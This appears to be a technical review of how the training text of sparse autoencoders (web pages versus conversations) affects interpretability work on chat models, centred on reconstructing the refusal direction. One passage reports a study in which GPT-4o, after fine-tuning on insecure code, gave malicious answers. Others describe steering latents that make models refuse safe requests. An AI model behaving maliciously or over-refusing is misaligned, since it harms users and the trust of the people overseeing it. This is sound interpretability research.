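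In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (2024), McGrath, Balsam and colleagues at Goodfire describe an SAE trained only on conversations. They found groups of latents for biomedical knowledge, physics, programming and the sounds of words, a range they call surprisingly broad. They also found latents for text that recurs in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. Many of these sat apart from the rest on a map of the SAE's latents, possibly because the SAE had memorised the recurring text.

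These SAEs are also harder to use for studying harmful requests. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains graphic descriptions of crimes, and the SAEs learned latents for them, which Goodfire removed before release. According to McGrath and colleagues, this removed about 30% of the latents for the 8B model and 3.5% for the 70B model, including dead latents. A latent for some kind of crime may therefore be missing because of moderation rather than the training text. Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the full versions.

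### Qwen, OLMo and gpt-oss

*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, covers every layer of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models. Six are base models, and the seventh, Qwen3.5 27B, is a chat model. The Qwen Team trained all the SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens sampled from its own pretraining data, according to Alibaba Cloud. The label "web text" fits this data less well than the other suites' data, because Qwen's base models had already trained on conversations and the sample may include some, in an unknown proportion. The Qwen Team uses the SAEs for tasks close to an assistant's work, including detecting toxic text in several languages and producing safety training data.

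A month later, He, Wang and colleagues instead trained SAEs only for chat versions of Qwen3, but they used text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They trained on 90% of a 10-billion-token sample and tested on the rest, so the published reconstruction scores were also measured on web pages.

He, Wang and colleagues then used the SAEs to make the models refuse. They gave the model a text in which a request for help with hacking was followed by a refusal, and selected latents that fired often and strongly on the assistant's words. Some of these latents did push the models toward refusing, which is some evidence that an SAE trained without conversations can still be useful for work on refusal. However, they counted any response as a refusal if it contained one of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry". An SAE could easily learn a latent for apologies from web text, and that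 latent might pass the test without representing the model's decision to refuse.

One 2026 experiment used dictionaries from three different recipes side by side. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, looked for latents that make a model reason step by step when the prompt asks for a bare answer. They used Goodfire's SAEs for Llama and Gemma Scope 2 for Gemma. For two Qwen3 models they trained their own, solely on a sample of pretraining text from another model, SmolLM2. Activating the chosen latents at the start of the reply raised accuracy on school mathematics problems in all six models they tested:

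| Model | SAE training text | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Conversations | 24.5% | 73.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Pretraining text, then conversations | 18.2% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | Pretraining text | 34.5% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Pretraining text | 7.9% | 60.6% |

Pretraining text alone was enough to find useful latents here, perhaps because it contains many worked solutions. The table doesn't show which recipes work better, because the models, the layers and the number of latents activated also differed.

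Some researchers train small SAEs on conversations for a single study. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes SAEs with 4,096 latents trained on 200,000 tokens of the UltraChat chat dataset. In batches of 2,048 tokens, that would be about 98 training steps, fewer than the 100 the paper allots to learning-rate warmup, so the token count may be a misprint. If the count is correct, these SAEs were trained on a twenty-fifth as much data as the smallest run by Ghosh and colleagues, in which hardly any latents were stable.

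An individual's repository hosts SAEs for OLMo 3 7B Think, a reasoning model from the Allen Institute for AI. These SAEs were trained on a mix of pretraining text sampled from Dolma and instruction examples from Dolci. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAEs, hosts many more from individual researchers. Its *GPT-OSS-20B* page lists SAEs with 131,000 latents that Andy Arditi released for OpenAI's open model in September 2025, and by 2026 the site also listed SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and two sizes of OLMo 3. A model's name and an SAE's width do not reveal the training text, so users need to check the training recipe before they treat one of these as a chat SAE.

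### FAST: a method for chat models

Li and colleagues designed Finetuning-aligned Sequential Training (FAST) for chat models. They pooled five public collections of conversations and instructions, including LMSYS-Chat-1M, and removed overlapping examples, which left about 4.76 million. They put each example in the model's chat template, cut it off at 8,192 tokens if necessary, and ran it through the model separately. They then shuffled the activations and trained an SAE on them in the usual way.

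For comparison, they trained two sets of SAEs on text packed into blocks of 2,048 tokens, one using the Pile and the other using the same conversations as FAST. These two sets differ only in their text, while the packed-conversation set differs from FAST mainly in the packing. They trained all the SAEs on 40.96 million tokens, using seven models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and tested reconstruction on 5,000 held-out conversations.

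| Training | Error on template tokens, ReLU SAE for Qwen2.5 7B (log₂) | Latents with a clear meaning, Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, packed | 5.20 | 7.0% |
| Conversations, packed | 1.51 | 10.2% |
| Conversations, one at a time (FAST) | 0.65 | 21.1% |

The errors are base-2 logarithms, so a drop of 1 means half the error. The fall from 5.20 to 0.65 is a 23-fold reduction. Most of it came from replacing the Pile with conversations, which reduced the error by a factor of 13. Processing the conversations separately instead of packing them together reduced it by a further factor of 1.8. In the corresponding JumpReLU results, the factors were about 17 and 3.2.

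Those errors are for template tokens only, and the differences across all tokens can be slight. For one SAE on Llama 3.2 3B, switching to conversations lowered the error by about 15%, and separate processing lowered it by another 2%. This contrast would make sense if the few template tokens are the main thing web text lacks.

Packing had a larger effect on how interpretable the latents were. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate how consistent a pattern there was in the five texts that most activated each latent. The share of latents with a clear pattern doubled when they stopped packing. To check that its longer limit on text length was not responsible, they limited FAST to 2,048 tokens in a test on Llama 3.1 8B, and the results hardly changed. When they put 512 tokens of unrelated text before each conversation, the training signal became noisier.

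Li and colleagues describe both Gemma Scope and Llama Scope as using packed blocks. This may be wrong for Llama Scope, since He, Shu and colleagues report cutting each document at 1,024 tokens and starting each one with its own marker.

FAST's SAEs were also trained on only about a hundredth as many tokens as the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. The SAEs trained on the Pile might have handled conversations better after billions of tokens, and Ghosh and colleagues' results suggest that many latents in all three sets would have changed with more training. The reconstruction tests used only conversations, so they don't measure how much reconstruction quality a FAST SAE loses on ordinary web text.

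## The refusal direction, with web text and with chat text

The public suites differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of their training text by comparing them. In November 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy published a cleaner comparison in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*. They trained two SAEs on the same chat model, one with web text and the other with conversations, and checked how well each could reconstruct the model's refusal direction. They consider this a harder and more practical test than the usual search through an existing SAE for latents that seem interpretable.

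### Two dictionaries for one chat model

The model was Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, an assistant from Alibaba with about half a billion parameters. Kissane and colleagues recorded its residual stream at layer 13 of 24, where they had previously found a refusal direction that worked well for steering. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents, used ReLU, and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

One SAE was trained on a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, and the other on conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M. The experiment therefore compares 0% chat data with 100% and does not test a mixture.

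Kissane and colleagues formatted both kinds of text with Qwen's chat template, wrapping each Pile document as a user's message, as Lieberum and colleagues had done. A lack of template tokens therefore can't explain the Pile dictionary's results. But its training text had no assistant replies, and rarely had a harmful request before the template tokens. Most public web-text SAEs have never trained on template tokens, so they might do worse on this test than the Pile dictionary.

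Kissane and colleagues first ran the standard scores, testing each dictionary on both kinds of text.

| Test text | Training text | Explained variance | L0 | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | LMSYS | 81.16% | 57 | 0.390 |
| LMSYS | Pile | 75.42% | 75 | 0.502 |
| Pile, in chat template | LMSYS | 74.15% | 71 | 0.616 |
| Pile, in chat template | Pile | 80.81% | 63 | 0.280 |

Each dictionary did better on the kind of text it had trained on, and used fewer latents there. Training on the other kind of text lowered explained variance by about the same amount in both cases, 6 or 7 percentage points. Measured by delta loss, dropping web text entirely hurt results on web text more than it helped on chat text. On the Pile, the LMSYS dictionary added 0.34 more to the loss than the Pile dictionary did, while on chat text the Pile dictionary added 0.11 more than the LMSYS dictionary did. These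 are averages over 20 samples of 2,048 tokens, so small differences may be noise.

The table shows no sign of a serious problem with refusal. The two dictionaries score almost the same on chat text, 96.18% and 95.07%, though loss recovered is a generous measure.

### Rebuilding the direction

Kissane and colleagues computed the refusal direction from 64 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. With x as the model's activation at the last token of each prompt, it is

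r = mean of x (harmful) − mean of x (harmless)

For the SAE's version, they passed the same activations through the SAE and took the difference between the average reconstructions. The decoder's fixed offset cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

r̂ = mean of x̂ (harmful) − mean of x̂ (harmless) = W_dec μ

where μ = mean of f(x) (harmful) − mean of f(x) (harmless)

The list μ has one number for each latent, measuring how much more strongly the latent fires at the end of harmful requests than at the end of harmless ones. The reconstructed direction is the sum of all the latents' directions, weighted by these numbers. The weight is positive if a latent fires more strongly on harmful requests, negative if it fires more strongly on harmless ones, and zero if it fires equally on both, however active it is. Kissane and colleagues rescaled the latents so that every direction had length 1, which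 makes the weights comparable.

They then compared r̂ with r in two ways. Cosine similarity measures only how closely their directions match. The relative squared error, ‖r − r̂‖² / ‖r‖², also depends on their lengths. If r̂ pointed in the same direction as r but were half as long, the cosine similarity would be 1 and the relative squared error would be 0.25.

The LMSYS dictionary did clearly better on both measures, even though it had fewer latents active per token on chat text (57 versus 75).

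### One latent against thirty-two

A reconstruction that spreads over hundreds of latents is hard to interpret even if it is accurate. Kissane and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the direction a few latents could account for:

1. They ranked each dictionary's latents by the absolute size of their weights in μ.
2. They took the directions d₁, …, d_k of the top k latents.
3. They used linear regression to find the coefficients that brought c₁d₁ + … + c_k d_k as close as possible to r.
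4. They computed the relative error and repeated the process for other values of k.

The regression replaces the SAE's latent activations with the best possible coefficients, so it tests whether the dictionary contains the right directions, separately from whether the encoder activates them by the right amounts.

A single latent from the LMSYS dictionary came closer to the refusal direction than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary.

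An invented example shows how a gap like this can arise. With a least-squares fit, the relative error equals 1 minus the squared cosine between the fit and the target. One latent with a cosine of 0.6 to the refusal direction leaves an error of 0.64. Suppose another dictionary has only latents with a cosine of 0.1, all at right angles to each other. Each reduces the error by 0.01, so it takes 36 of them to reach the same error. Enough such latents can still reconstruct most of the direction, but a researcher who inspected them one at a time might never notice that they were related to refusal.

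Kissane and colleagues inspected the three latents with the largest weights in each dictionary by looking at the passages that activated each one most in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text. They describe their interpretations as shallow.

| Dictionary | Weight in μ | Where the latent fires |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | +1.55 | Template tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
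| LMSYS | +0.92 | The same place, often after a sexual request |
| LMSYS | −0.79 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |
| Pile | +1.18 | Template tokens, often at the end of the assistant's reply |
| Pile | +0.99 | Line breaks and sometimes template tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Pile | −0.84 | Template tokens at the end of a harmless request |

The Pile dictionary did have a latent for the end of a harmless request, probably because almost every wrapped document was harmless text followed by template tokens. Harmful text followed by those tokens must have been very rare, and rare concepts tend not to get a latent.

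Kissane and colleagues read the Pile latent closest to the refusal direction as a general latent for references to harm. It often fired on words such as "bomb" or "terrorists", and less specifically at the end of a request. They suggest that the Pile has plenty of text about harmful things but few instructions to do them. A causal check was consistent with these readings. The best LMSYS latent influenced the model's refusals more than the best Pile latent did, and slightly more than the refusal direction itself.

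The LMSYS dictionary has two latents for the end of a harmful request, one of which leans toward sexual content. This could be a mild case of feature splitting. A reader of the post asked whether training on refusals alone would be too narrow. The reply was a guess that it would probably cause an inconvenient amount of splitting.

### The model or the text

To find out how much the choice of model mattered, Kissane and colleagues trained two more SAEs on the activations of the base model, Qwen1.5 0.5B, using the same tokens, formatting and settings. They tested all four SAEs on the chat model's refusal direction.

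The dictionary trained on the base model and chat text reconstructed the refusal direction more faithfully than the one trained on the chat model and web text, and its closest single latent was nearer to that direction. For this task, training on chat text mattered more than using the chat model. The standard scores again barely reflected the effect of the text. The two base-model dictionaries explained 80.07% and 79.33% of the variance on their respective training texts, with 54 and 56 latents active.

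Developers train chat models to refuse, but activations from a base model could also yield a refusal direction. A base model that has processed a harmful request may well represent that the request is harmful, whether or not it goes on to refuse. Kissane and colleagues also found that base models already refuse a substantial number of requests, in earlier work cited in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026).

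Using Qwen may also have helped. Galichin and colleagues found that their web-text SAEs lost unusually little accuracy on the chat versions of Qwen2.5, and attributed this to the conversations in the base models' training data. If the older Qwen1.5 base model was also trained on conversations, it would be unusually similar to its chat version, and the choice between them would matter less than it does for Gemma or Llama.

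Kissane and colleagues also trained an SAE on only the users' messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M. It was trained on 100 million tokens, a quarter as many as the other SAEs, but it still reconstructed the refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the Pile. It also did better on many of the other tests.

The refusal direction comes from a token before the reply, so an SAE shouldn't need replies to learn it. The experiment therefore gives no information about concepts the model uses while answering. Kissane and colleagues suggest that on-policy replies might work better for those concepts than the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M, but they did not test this.

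### One run for each condition

Kissane and colleagues call their post an interim report and list its main weaknesses. They studied one small model, trained one SAE for each condition, and used only the standard ReLU design.

Single runs are a concern because what an SAE learns depends on the random seed that sets its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, varying only the seed. They paired up the latents of two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, and 42% between SAEs with 32,768 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine Pythia SAEs trained with different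 seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents had clear meanings, so a convincing explanation doesn't guarantee that a latent would turn up again. Latents that fired least often were the least likely to have a match. A latent for the end of a harmful request fires on very few tokens, so it may not have one.

Newer work suggests that the risk was fairly small for the SAE design that Kissane and colleagues used. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a latent similar to a given one would appear in another run. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Their SAEs had 16,384 latents and were trained on the residual stream of GPT-2.

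| SAE design | L0 | Stable latents | Unstable latents | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 81% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 62% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 52% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

The ReLU SAE in the table has about the same L0 as the LMSYS dictionary. It is more stable but reconstructs less accurately, so the designs that most researchers now prefer also depend more on the seed. Stability also depends on training length. The unstable share of a TopK SAE fell early in training and levelled off at about 8% by 10 billion tokens, while training for both the Pile and LMSYS dictionaries stopped at 400 million.

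Gerasimov and colleagues also found that although unstable latents change from run to run, together they span nearly the same region of the activation space, which each SAE divides up differently. If this holds for Qwen, a second pair of SAEs would probably give a similar overall cosine, which uses all the latents together. The count of 32 latents against one is less reliable, because it depends on whether one run happened to produce a single latent in the right place. The size of that gap could change considerably, but it is wide enough that a reversal seems unlikely, particularly since the GPT-2 comparisons described earlier found far more overlap between seeds than between training texts.

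### Whether there is one direction to find

The experiment treats the refusal direction as a known right answer. Since 2025, several groups have questioned whether refusal has only one direction.

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, using the chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Some involved harm, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others involved requests that were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were a person. The directions for hate speech and crime were close, with a cosine of 0.92. The direction from a general collection of unsafe requests was the nearest of the eleven to the one Arditi and colleagues had found. It had a cosine of 0.73 with the crime direction and only 0.13 with the direction for incomplete requests.

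These figures show how much the target depends on the choice of prompts. Even a latent that perfectly matched the general safety direction would, at best, fit the crime direction with a relative error of 0.46. Absolute scores on a test like this therefore mean little. The comparison between the Pile and LMSYS dictionaries is more reliable because both had the same target.

Counting latents can also favour a less accurate dictionary. Suppose a model has two equally strong refusal concepts at right angles to each other, and the measured refusal direction is their average. A dictionary with one latent for each concept needs both to rebuild the average, and either one alone leaves an error of 0.5. A dictionary with a single latent that blends the two concepts rebuilds it perfectly. The blended dictionary would score better in the regression, even though the other describes the model more accurately.

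This could make the LMSYS dictionary look somewhat better than it is, but it can hardly explain the whole result. For it to do so, the Pile dictionary would have to contain dozens of separate, accurate refusal latents, but its top latents fire on line breaks and at the ends of replies.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that affect refusal independently of one another, so that removing one from the model's activations barely changes how strongly the others are present. They found several, including one in Gemma 2 2B that was independent of the usual mean-difference direction. Directions found later in the search had weaker effects on refusal. The researchers suggest that the model may have only a limited number of such directions, or that the search gets harder with each added constraint.

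*Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety study, extends this approach to three models and gives some support for using a single direction. Most of the separation between harmful and harmless requests lay along the first direction, and in the worst cases almost none was left by the third. But for the benchmark's fourth-tier languages, even the first direction barely separated the two. A refusal direction computed from English prompts may therefore be a poor target for testing a dictionary on other languages.

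Joad and colleagues' SAE results help explain why a single direction can work so well even though refusal has several. For each of the eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 latents that best distinguished refusals from other responses. All eleven lists shared about half their latents (591 at layer 9, 517 at layer 20 and 421 at layer 31). The remaining latents were more specific to a subject or to a style of refusing, such as a short reply saying that the model doesn't understand. When they steered the models, the choice of direction mainly changed the wording of the refusals. A test based on one average direction probably measures how well a dictionary covers what the categories have in common, and would miss most differences in how dictionaries represent particular kinds of refusal.

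### Evidence from larger models

The full comparison uses the refusal direction to test two SAEs that differ only in their training text. No published study appears to have repeated it on a larger model, but several have covered parts of it.

The idea for the experiment came from an observation about a larger model, Gemma 2 2B. Krzyzanowski had noticed that its refusal direction was spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope SAE, which was trained on pretraining text. Galichin and colleagues later measured this for the same model with their own SAE, a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents trained on the base model's activations on 2 billion tokens of web text. They chose the latents that fired most strongly in the chat model on harmful requests relative to harmless ones, and fitted them to the refusal direction.

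| Latents used | Relative error | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.991 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.912 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.811 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.738 | 0.51 |

With 64 latents, almost three quarters of the squared length was still missing. This agrees with what Kissane and colleagues found for the Pile dictionary, but on a model several times as large, with twice as many latents and five times as many training tokens. Galichin and colleagues used a slightly stricter method, with only positive coefficients and only latents that were more active on harmful requests. That excluded latents for the end of a harmless request, one of which was among the top three in both Qwen dictionaries. They did not test a chat dictionary on refusal, so they repeated only the web-text half of the experiment.

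In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) continued to train Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on LMSYS-Chat-1M. The cosine between the SAEs' reconstruction of the refusal direction and the true direction rose from 0.86 to 0.98. Yeo and colleagues call this a slight improvement, but differences between cosines close to 1 can look smaller than they are. At 0.86, the reconstruction misses at least 26% of the direction's squared length, and at 0.98 it misses at least 4%.

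The starting value of 0.86 is high for an SAE without any chat training. Yeo and colleagues used every latent in the dictionary, while Galichin and colleagues used at most 64. The two results suggest that a web-text dictionary can contain most of the refusal direction, spread across many latents. Training on chat text may both improve accuracy and concentrate the direction in fewer latents.

Joad and colleagues' work is the main reason for caution about larger models. They used the Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, which were trained on wrapped documents, much like the Pile dictionary. When they rebuilt the eleven refusal directions from latents they had linked to refusal, the average cosines with the originals ranged from 0.85 to 0.97. These SAEs had trained on at least ten times as many tokens as the Pile dictionary, for a model with far more parameters, and either difference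 might have helped. But they selected latents by how often each fired on refused requests, and they had no chat dictionary for comparison. The cosines therefore don't show whether one or two latents would have been enough, or how much better a chat dictionary would have done.

Li and colleagues varied the text used to train sparse autoencoders on models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their large gains on template tokens are consistent with the Qwen result, because the refusal direction comes from those tokens. However, they measured general reconstruction and did not test refusal.

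None of these studies shows what happens when some chat text is added to web text. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained on such a mixture. About 86% of the examples came from FineWeb, 10% were conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat (a collection of chats with ChatGPT), and 1.5% were toxic text about demographic groups. The mixture contained about 2 billion tokens.

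When O'Brien and colleagues amplified certain single latents from the resulting dictionaries, a model refused more unsafe requests, but it also refused more safe ones and did worse on general benchmarks. A chat share of around 10% can therefore be enough to produce a usable refusal latent. They used the same mixture for every SAE and had no web-only dictionary for comparison, so it is less clear whether those latents needed the conversations.

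## What web-text dictionaries already capture in chat models

Refusal is a hard test for a dictionary that has never trained on conversations, but such dictionaries do well on broader tests. They reconstruct most of a chat model's activity, and researchers have used their latents to trace and change how chat models behave. However, the two most common measures of how good these dictionaries are give conflicting results.

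### Running a base model's dictionary on its chat version

In July 2024, four months before publishing the refusal-direction experiment, the same researchers reported more encouraging results. They trained one SAE on the base model Mistral-7B and another on its chat version, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and was trained on residual stream activations at layer 16, using 800 million tokens of the Pile. They then tested both SAEs on the chat model, again with text from the Pile.

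| SAE trained on | Delta loss in the chat model | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 60.9% |
| Chat model | 0.08 | 69.2% |

By delta loss, the base model's SAE is almost as good as the one made for the chat model. By explained variance, it misses 39.1% where the other misses 30.8%, about a quarter more. (These scores leave out the fewer than 1% of tokens with unusually large activations, which did not transfer.)

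To test the SAEs on conversations, the researchers had the chat model answer about 50 instructions and measured reconstruction separately on the prompts and the replies. Both SAEs did worse than on the Pile, but the base model's SAE still came close to the chat model's, especially on loss. Neither had trained on conversations, so the unfamiliar text probably hurt reconstruction more than applying the base model's SAE to the chat model did.

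A smaller Qwen model gave similar results, but Gemma v1 2B did not. Its base model's SAE failed on the chat model, apparently because chat training had changed the weights far more than usual. Anyone planning to reuse a dictionary could first compare the base and chat weights, which takes much less work than training an SAE.

This problem did not appear in the next generation of Gemma. Lieberum and colleagues had the chat version of Gemma 2 9B write 1,024 replies to prompts from the data Google had used to fine-tune Gemini 1.0 Ultra. When they replaced the chat model's activations with SAE reconstructions, SAEs trained on the base model raised the loss almost as little as SAEs trained on the chat model. The gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was larger. Neither set of SAEs was trained on conversations, so the comparison measures only the effect of which model they were trained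 on.

He, Shu and colleagues tested 64 of their Llama Scope SAEs, two at each layer, on 4,000 conversations from WildChat. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, only the two SAEs at the last layer showed a significant rise in delta loss or L0. The larger SAE at layer 15 even seemed to do better in the chat model than in the base model it was trained on, with a delta loss of 0.090 compared with 0.162. He, Shu and colleagues warn that errors may do less harm on the chat tasks. The base-model figure also appears to come from SlimPajama, in which case the comparison changes the text as well as the model. For the chat model they report only loss and L0, not the measure on which transfer had looked weaker.

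Other studies found that SAEs transfer worst at the last layers. *DLM-Scope* (2026) used Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which generates text by filling in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. SAEs from its base model worked well in the instruction-tuned version at five depths, up to layer 23, but a gap in loss appeared at layer 27. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the largest drift of any latent during training was 0.013 at layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 at layer 27. Most transfer results come from middle layers, so they may be too optimistic for late ones.

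### Why loss and explained variance disagree

Let e = x − x̂ be the error in a reconstruction. FVU depends on the squared length of e and counts errors in every direction equally. Delta loss depends on what the rest of the model does with the error. For a small error it is approximately

Δloss ≈ −g · e + ½ eᵀHe

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation, and the matrix H describes how the gradient changes. If the later layers hardly use a direction to predict the next token, g and H are close to zero along it. An SAE that misses that direction completely can explain much less of the variance while barely increasing the loss.

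Lieberum and colleagues hypothesize that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing concepts, and adds some chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base model's dictionary would miss the new concepts, which would raise the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) but barely change the loss. The Mistral results fit this hypothesis, with explained variance 8.3 percentage points lower and loss only 0.02 higher.

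A concept with little effect on the average token may still determine what the assistant does. Suppose a model has written a refusal of 256 tokens, and a faulty reconstruction makes the first token 13 times less likely. The loss on that token rises by about 2.56, but the average over the reply rises by only 0.01. The loss on the remaining tokens barely changes, because the test has the model predict each one from the original text before it. Once "I'm sorry" is in the context, even a model running on faulty reconstructions can predict that an apology will follow. If the model had to write its own reply from the same reconstructions, it might not refuse at all.

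A lower loss on the user's words doesn't necessarily mean a better reconstruction. Lieberum and colleagues were surprised to find that inserting a base model's SAE sometimes improved the chat model's predictions of user prompts. For harmful prompts in the chat template, Yeo and colleagues report a loss of 5.646 for the unmodified chat version of Gemma 2 2B. With Gemma Scope's base-model SAEs, the loss was lower at all five layers they tested, down to 5.365. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict users, so a reconstruction that omits part of what that training added could predict them better.

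The choice of comparison can also make the loss gap look small. On replies to harmless instructions, Yeo and colleagues measured a normal loss of 0.299, which rose by 0.13 to 0.18 with the base-model SAEs, yet loss recovered was still 98% or 99%. After further training on conversations, the same SAEs raised the loss by only 0.02 to 0.04. Much of the loss that a web-text dictionary adds may therefore come from its training text. Lieberum and colleagues could not have detected this effect because they compared two web-text dictionaries.

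### Latents for misaligned personas

A few latents connected with a behaviour may be enough to investigate it, even if the dictionary doesn't reconstruct everything. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a web-text dictionary this way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on insecure code or on wrong advice about car maintenance, when it unexpectedly also began to give malicious answers to unrelated questions.

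They trained their SAE on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents and 2.1 million latents. They expected that the representations behind this kind of generalisation form during pretraining. They then ran the SAE on the chat model before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and narrowed down the latents in stages:

1. They averaged each latent's activation over 44 test prompts in both versions of the model, and ranked the latents by how much they had risen.
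2. They added each of the top 1,000 latents to the activations of the original chat model and checked whether its answers became malicious.
3. They kept the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these latents from the fine-tuned models made their answers less malicious.

Wang and colleagues call the strongest latent the toxic persona latent. In web text, it activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations, it activates on requests for offensive material and on prompts that tell the model to play an unscrupulous character. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in their main set of fine-tuning experiments. Its activation also increased when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though those models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Several of the other nine latents represent sarcasm, including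 satirical bad advice.

So a dictionary built from a base model and web text can contain latents that control a chat model's behaviour. But villains and satirists are common on the web, so a dictionary of this size would be expected to have latents for them. The comparison was also between two versions of the same assistant, separated by a short round of fine-tuning, so the SAE did not have to represent whatever had turned the base model into an assistant. Wang and colleagues say that longer training may require other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary for two models. They also knew which behaviour they were looking for and had prompts that produced it.

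### Refusal latents in the public suites

Studies of refusal in 2025 also used web-text dictionaries, sometimes without drawing attention to it. Yeo and colleagues studied the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, all trained on base models. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* (Lee, Breck and Arditi, 2025) used Gemma Scope on the same Gemma model. Its SAEs must also have been trained on the base model, because Gemma Scope has chat-model SAEs only for the 9B model.

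Yeo and colleagues began with the ten latents at each layer whose directions were closest to the refusal direction. They estimated how strongly each one affected the first word of the reply and kept the top 20 across all layers. Changing these latents' activations changed how often the models refused.

Yeo and colleagues then repeated the search separately for each of seven harmful topics. Seven latents in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared in the results for every topic, and these shared latents had more influence on refusal than the topic-specific ones. The topic-specific latents seemed to act through the shared ones. When they were suppressed, the shared latents' activation fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama, compared with 5% and 19% when randomly chosen latents were suppressed.

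The texts that activate the shared latents suggest that the dictionaries learned them from disclaimers, which are common on the web. These texts include warnings to use a remedy with caution, advice to leave a job to a specialist, and notices that a page is for information only. In the chat models, the latents are most active on the template tokens at the end of a harmful request, which were absent from the SAEs' training data.

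Lee, Breck and Arditi traced refusal back to an earlier layer. They calculated which changes to the activations at layer 5 would most increase the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15, and looked for latents that pointed the same way. They tried this on three requests that the model normally answered, about hugging someone, running an experiment with a new bacterium, and getting a client to pay. When they added a latent for infectious disease to the activations on the experiment request, the model refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. On the payment request, a latent for scams made it refuse to help with fraud. They wrote the three requests to be borderline, so the method may work less well on ordinary prompts.

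These results suggest that web-text dictionaries represent the reasons for a refusal fairly well, since sex, disease and fraud are common subjects on the web. They represent the refusal itself less well. A latent for disclaimers may substitute for one that means "the assistant is about to refuse", but it would also fire on a label that warns about side effects. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the latents they selected did not look relevant or easy to interpret, and recommend training more SAEs on chat models.

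### Old concepts in new places

A disclaimer latent that fires on template tokens is an example of what Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. They propose that chat training mostly changes the contexts in which the model's existing concepts become active, and rarely creates new ones. If so, a web-text dictionary would already contain most of the directions a chat model uses.

Galichin and colleagues tested this on base and chat versions of six models, two each from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths. Their SAEs were trained on SlimPajama, with 100 latents active per token. Switching the base model's input from web text to conversations raised the FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2% to 3%, so about two thirds of the extra error came from the text. The text also mattered more than the model in the Qwen refusal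 experiment.

The transferred SAEs did about 9% worse than reference SAEs trained on the chat models with conversations, even though the reference SAEs had trained on only a quarter as many tokens. The gap would probably be wider if both had trained on the same number of tokens.

For direct evidence of drift, they ran both versions of each model on the same web pages and compared the activations token by token. They kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, which were about 13% to 17% of the total, and calculated two ratios:

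Explained ratio = ‖x_chat − SAE(x_chat)‖² / ‖x_chat − x_base‖²

Intersection ratio = (latents active in both models) / (latents active in either model)

The explained ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, so the SAE's reconstruction was closer to the chat model's activation than the base model's activation was. The intersection ratio was between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model has 100 active latents per token, the two models share about 67 of them at a ratio of 0.5 and about 18 at a ratio of 0.1. The same dictionary could reconstruct both models' activations, but with largely different latents.

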